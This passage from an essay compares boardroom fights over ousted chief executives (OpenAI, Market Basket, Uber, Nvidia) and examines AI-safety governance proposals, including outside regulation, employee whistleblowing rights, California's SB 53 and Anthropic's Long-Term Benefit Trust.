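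The staff's loyalty gave Arthur T. his leverage, but he secured his position by buying a majority stake. In May 2025, however, a board backed by his three sisters, who by then owned most of the company, put him on leave while lawyers investigated, and in September it dismissed him. The stores stayed open and stocked during those months.

Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber in June 2017, after five large investors demanded it in a letter. Uber had been through months of scandal and an outside inquiry into sexual harassment and its workplace culture. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but Uber had well over 10,000. Kalanick kept a board seat and a large block of votes. Benchmark, one of the five investors, sued him in August, and at the end of that month the board hired Dara Khosrowshahi from Expedia to replace him. Kalanick had spent years building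 relationships with his investors, but those relationships did not save him once the investors saw him as a danger to their money.

The most recent case is Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that its co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of several affairs, including one with a businesswoman whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China, which Beijing denies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) reported that the board accepted his resignation unanimously and that its chairman, Harvey Jones, said a few days later that it did not intend to reinstate him.

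Employees objected at once. An internal post supporting Huang drew more than 1,600 comments, mostly in favour of his return, according to a WIRED report cited in Kanchwala's *Nvidia Employees Demand Jensen Huang's Return As CEO Hours After Resignation*. Within three days, an open letter had over 150,000 signatures. The organisers said more than 7,500 came from current Nvidia employees, but Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that nobody could verify them. The board was still refusing to reinstate him on 17 November (Stan, 2026, *Trump backs Huang's return; Nvidia board says no*).

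President Trump then asked Vice President Vance to work with the board, and the administration assured the directors that Huang was not facing criminal charges and posed no security risk, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026). One anonymous source cited in Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* said Trump also dialled into a board meeting. On 23 November, 11 days after Huang resigned, the board voted unanimously to take him back, and Trump said he had convinced the directors.

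Trump and Huang had a relationship before the crisis; Trump had given Huang the National Medal of Science in October. But money was also involved. Huang's exit had pushed the stock market into a correction, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Peck, 2026), and Nvidia's shares rose 34% on the day he returned. Gioino reported that Trump owned between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside advisers manage his holdings.

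In fairness to the directors, the government's assurances may have changed the facts as well as the pressure on them. Nvidia said that its board had met Huang and was satisfied with his "candor", the quality that OpenAI's directors had found lacking in Altman. It also said that independent directors would continue their investigation. Kathleen Day, a lecturer at the Johns Hopkins business school, was not persuaded and told AsiaOne that shareholders should demand a new board.

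| Case | Staff response | Who with money or power backed him | Time to the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | Nearly all signed the letter | Microsoft and other investors | 5 days | Returned |
| Demoulas, Market Basket, 2014 | Deliveries stopped | His side of the family and its lenders | About 9 weeks | Returned and bought control |
| Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | Over 1,000 signed a petition | Some shareholders, but five large investors had forced him out | About 10 weeks | Replaced |
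| Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | Strong support, of uncertain size | The US president | 11 days | Returned |

All three men who returned had support from someone who could supply or withhold something the company badly needed. Kalanick had friends and a petition, but important investors were against him. This pattern fits resource dependence better than friendship alone. Still, three cases chosen for their different endings cannot establish a rule, and they differ in important ways. Nvidia's directors owed a duty to shareholders, who plainly wanted Huang back, while OpenAI's directors owed theirs to a charitable mission.

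The Nvidia case is also a reason not to put too much weight on whether a board explains its decision. Newspapers widely reported the grounds for Huang's departure, but many employees and investors still wanted him back. The case doesn't suggest that closer ties would have made OpenAI's directors firmer, either. Two of Nvidia's directors had served since 1993, and the board still reversed itself within two weeks.

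### When time helps the board

When the reasons for a dismissal are secret, speed favours the better-connected side, because people who can't judge the evidence rely on people they know. The approaching tender offer made this worse for the board, since OpenAI's employees could not comfortably wait for an investigation. Altman could also reach nearly everyone who mattered by phone on the first evening, while Shear had to introduce himself first.

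A board that has months rather than a weekend can finish an inquiry, recruit a permanent successor, and promote people who stay. Meanwhile, the ousted chief executive's supporters have to turn their threats to leave into signed contracts, and some will lose interest or find the new chief executive tolerable. Uber's investors acted after a long public scandal, and its board then had the summer to find a replacement. Market Basket's board suspended its chief executive in 2025 and took more than three months to dismiss him.

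Delay helps a board only if the company can keep working in the meantime. In 2014 Market Basket lost sales every day, and the longer the dispute lasted, the less the majority's shares were worth. OpenAI was less exposed because a small staff could probably have kept its existing models running on Microsoft's computers for a while. But every week of uncertainty would have given rivals another chance to hire its researchers.

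OpenAI's directors had considered a slower approach. 中国企业家杂志 reports that Toner at one point proposed setting Altman specific targets and assessing him after 12 months, and that another option was to remove only Brockman from the board. Sutskever thought Altman would meet the targets but the management problems would remain. He may have been right, but a year of documented reviews would have given the directors a written case that did not depend on Murati's screenshots. Waiting was also less risky than Sutskever seems to have believed, because Altman had lacked the votes to fill the board with his friends since the summer.

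## What did people concerned with AI safety learn from it?

OpenAI's board was the best-known attempt to put people with no financial stake in charge of a leading AI company, so its defeat mattered a great deal to those who had hoped such boards would keep AI safe. They were arguing about the firing within a day. In *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers supported it and others thought it short-sighted. One guessed that the board was probably accusing Altman of dishonesty about safety commitments. This was a good guess, since the directors' complaints included the GPT-4 approvals, but people in the thread had only the board's short statement to go on.

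### The case for outside regulation

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to step in. Both had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure could become a model for other companies. Business Insider reported that they still stood by the decision to remove Altman.

They were also wary of bad regulation, and warned that large AI companies might shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Toner had been more specific in a TED talk that spring, where, according to OODA Loop, she called for outside audits of the top AI companies and a system for reporting AI incidents like the one used for plane crashes.

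Those proposals would help with a problem the directors had. An auditor with a legal right to the records could have checked what Altman told them about the GPT-4 safety approvals, without relying on luck or on Altman himself. But the directors would still have had to decide for themselves whether to keep him.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept this account. They wrote that the old board had asked them to serve and that they had first commissioned the WilmerHale review, which had not traced the firing to concern about product safety.

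Their reply exposes a weakness in the essay. Toner and McCauley used the crisis as evidence that profit defeats oversight, but their own board's secrecy and silence contributed a lot to the result, and a better-prepared board might have held out. They could answer that any system of oversight has to work with ordinary directors who make mistakes. They could also point out that Microsoft's offer and the tender offer gave employees financial reasons to back Altman however well the board behaved.

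In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas rejected both appointed boards and state regulation. They found it alarming that so much depended on four directors who had barely explained themselves, and they thought government bureaucracy was too slow to do better. They wanted companies to adopt a form of governance with a stronger claim to represent humanity's interests. But it is hard to decide who should vote. If OpenAI's employees had voted that weekend, they would have overwhelmingly chosen to reinstate Altman, and the general public knew even less than they did about the board's reasons.

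### A sound structure, badly used

Zvi Mowshowitz faulted the directors for explaining themselves so badly, but not for using their power. He argued that if they had again decided not to fire Altman, they would have had to watch him finish taking control of OpenAI and turn it into a personal empire. If he is right, the rules of OpenAI's nonprofit were good enough, but it needed directors who were better prepared.

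Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, published an account that week that fits this view. In 2022 he had told one of the directors that he was worried about OpenAI's safety precautions. The director had seen a demonstration of the model but had not tried it, and was confident they could get access if they asked. The account relies on Labenz's memory of a private conversation, and OpenAI had dropped him from the testing programme. Still, it suggests that a director with the legal right to examine the company's most important product had not yet tried it.

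The rules were partly to blame for the poor execution, because they made good execution difficult. They gave the directors the power to dismiss Altman but no regular way to find out what he was doing. A structure may not be sound if it works only when part-time directors can investigate their chief executive in secret without making a mistake.

### Earning trust before a crisis

Some effective altruists thought the failure had begun years earlier. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grant-maker, pledged $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Critics within the movement complained that it had given Altman money and credibility before it had good reason to trust him, then mostly avoided criticising him, and finally fired him without warning.

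The seat gave the movement a voice on the board at a time when OpenAI needed donors. By 2023, the $30 million grant made six years earlier equaled about 0.2% of what Microsoft had invested, and it no longer gave anyone much influence over the company. By then, the directors needed the confidence of OpenAI's employees.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a broader version of the argument in a July 2024 LessWrong essay, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He wrote that much of what the safety movement does, such as placing its members in companies and governments, looks to outsiders like an attempt to gain power, so they resist it even if the members mean well. He wanted the movement to put more effort into legitimacy, by persuading the public openly, and into competence. He was writing about the movement as a whole, but OpenAI's employees responded to the firing in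 much the way he described. They saw a few people they barely knew take control of their company without giving reasons.

This advice is hard to follow. Altman had spent more than a decade getting to know the people who helped him, and a director who comes to a few meetings a year cannot catch up. A director who became close to the executives might also find it harder to judge them. Trust also does not guarantee support, as Murati and Sutskever had shown.

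### Was the firing itself a mistake?

Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, published while the staff still seemed likely to leave, argued that the directors had harmed their own cause. OpenAI could not go back to being a small research organisation, because it needed to sell products to pay hundreds of top researchers and spend billions on training models. If the researchers followed Altman to Microsoft, dangerous AI would be developed almost as quickly, but under the control of companies such as Microsoft and Google, which might care even less about safety than OpenAI had under Altman.

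The researchers stayed, so this did not happen. The argument also assumes that the directors wanted to slow AI down, which Toner has denied. It is more persuasive as a criticism of the directors for acting without knowing whether the staff would leave, but a board that always avoided such risks could never remove a popular chief executive.

The harm to effective altruism was clearer. On the Monday of the crisis, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared it with the collapse a year earlier of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, of fraud two weeks before Altman's firing. The news site Semafor wrote that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* questioned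 Semafor's article the next day.

Semafor counted three of the six directors as having deep ties to the movement. The connection was reasonably clear for Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, but weaker for D'Angelo. In the forum thread, Lorenzo Buonanno pointed out that D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana. That shows that D'Angelo knew a major donor, as many people in Silicon Valley do.

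Semafor had better grounds for calling the directors inexperienced, since Sutskever later said the same under oath. But D'Angelo had run a company for years, and Sutskever had no more practice at firing people than the outside directors did. Their inexperience had no obvious connection to effective altruism.

Effective altruism's reputation was a problem for the directors even before they acted. The Wall Street Journal reported that people at OpenAI were worried that autumn about the press portraying them as "a bunch of effective altruists", and that some of the worry centred on Toner. After the firing, Scott Alexander, a blogger who defends the movement, complained that the only two things its critics could agree it had ever done were to endorse Bankman-Fried and to "bungle the recent OpenAI corporate coup". He thought this absurdly unfair to a movement that had paid for malaria nets and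 saved many thousands of lives.

### Employees as the check on the company

The employee letter had shown that OpenAI's staff could overturn a board decision. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter proposing that employees use their position to hold AI companies to account. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to change this. It said that few people other than employees could hold the companies to account until governments supervised them properly.

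The signers did not mention Altman's firing, but OpenAI had the most famous bespoke governance structure in the industry. Toner and McCauley had reached the same conclusion a few days earlier, but the signers proposed a more modest remedy. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to directors and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

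They had a recent grievance against OpenAI. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox had reported that the company was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had refused to sign when he left that April, expecting to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the terms once they became public. The terms give some support to the anonymous letter of 21 November 2023, which had attributed the staff's loyalty to fear and equity.

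The events of that November are also the best argument against relying on employees. The one time they used their collective power on a large scale, they restored a chief executive and rescued a share sale from which many of them expected to make millions. Employees will not necessarily act against their company's profits, especially if they own part of it. Whistleblowing is also harder than signing a popular letter, because a whistleblower doesn't have the protection of many other signatories.

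Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He did not blame the failed firing, but Sigal Samuel of Vox reported at the time that some insiders linked the departures to it. They had lost trust in Altman, partly because he had been willing to hollow out the company to get his job back.

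In April 2025, when OpenAI was planning to end the charity's control of the company, 12 former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit defending that control. At least four of them had also signed the 2024 letter. The two positions are consistent, because a structure can be insufficient and still be worth keeping. The brief's main argument was about promises OpenAI had made, including to people it was recruiting, and did not depend on whether the board had been right about Altman. A month later OpenAI said the charity would stay in control, crediting discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

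In September 2025, California enacted part of what the letter's signers wanted. SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such warnings and report what they receive to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law is only loosely connected to Altman's firing, since much of it descends from SB 1047, a broader 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

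SB 53 would probably not have helped Murati much. It protects people whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and she described her complaints about Altman as entirely about management. Her claim that he had wrongly said lawyers had cleared a model to skip review is closer to what the law covers, but she would still have needed reasonable grounds to think that it created a specific and substantial danger or broke the law. The quarterly reports might have helped the directors more, by giving them at least one regular source of information that did not depend on Altman choosing to tell them.

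### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic already had a different safeguard, its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 28 October 2023) described it three weeks before Altman's firing, so the trust cannot be a response to the crisis, although people have often judged it by what happened at OpenAI.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's commercial arm has been since 2025. But Anthropic explained that this legal form makes directors answerable only to shareholders. The trust is meant to provide the missing accountability. It has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it holds a single special share that pays nothing and elects a majority of the board, which is four of seven directors after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner,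 2026) reports that the trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. They do not run the company or set its strategy.

Four of the trust's five places are filled. The members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

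Critics of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have mostly asked who can overrule it. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The Harvard forum's description presented this as a failsafe for investors, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking the safety practices of AI companies, argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

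In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust. In October, the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Loops inferred that the power must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public, and urged Anthropic to publish it.

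The listing then changed who has the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders, through a jointly owned company, 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. It also creates a class of shares for employees, who can vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

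| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Anthropic, after its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most of the directors | The existing directors | The trust |
| The chief executive's own power | One board seat in six | One board seat in seven, and a share in the founders' 50.1% |
| Employees | No vote | A vote on limited matters |
| Large commercial partners | Microsoft had no vote on the chief executive | Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares |

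### Would the trust survive a similar week?

Suppose the four directors chosen by the trust dismissed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and nearly all the staff demanded him back. The founders could not vote those directors out, because only the trust elects and removes them. If the directors resigned under that pressure, the trustees would choose their successors. OpenAI's independent directors had no outside body to do this, and ended up negotiating their own replacement with Sam Altman, whom they had fired.

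But OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign because they had no vote. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could join the founders and overrule the trust without anyone leaving. The same rule would also offer some protection, since the founders could not get rid of an inconvenient trust without the staff's support. The outcome would then depend on whether employees believed the trustees or the founders, whom they work with every day.

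The trust also has to fill the seats it controls. loops reported that one of its four seats was vacant in early October 2026, so the remaining six directors could have split three against three. The chief executive would then have had the deciding vote, unless he had a conflict of interest. He would surely have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but three votes out of six would still not have been a majority.

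In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) used the third anniversary of Altman's firing to ask whether Anthropic's safeguards were any stronger than OpenAI's. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier noted that the founders had helped to choose the first trustees, which might preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. He had also seen no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

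OpenAI's reformed structure attracts similar doubts. Stokel-Walker reported that its charity can stop a release, but that Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thought the 2025 settlement was better than earlier proposals, but she worried about the directors who sit on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

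Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected Anthropic's stock market listing to increase the financial pressure on its trust. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic now has a share price, so employees and investors would see the cost of a dismissal within minutes.

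Anthropic's suppliers could also matter, although their shares carry no general vote. Zinner reports that Google and Amazon each own more than 13% of the company, and that contracts with several suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw on further financing. He found no sign that any supplier had used those contracts to press for anything. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying share sale, and had about $71 billion of commitments due within a year. Its directors would have more time than OpenAI's did before needing outside money, though the cash would not stop researchers from leaving.
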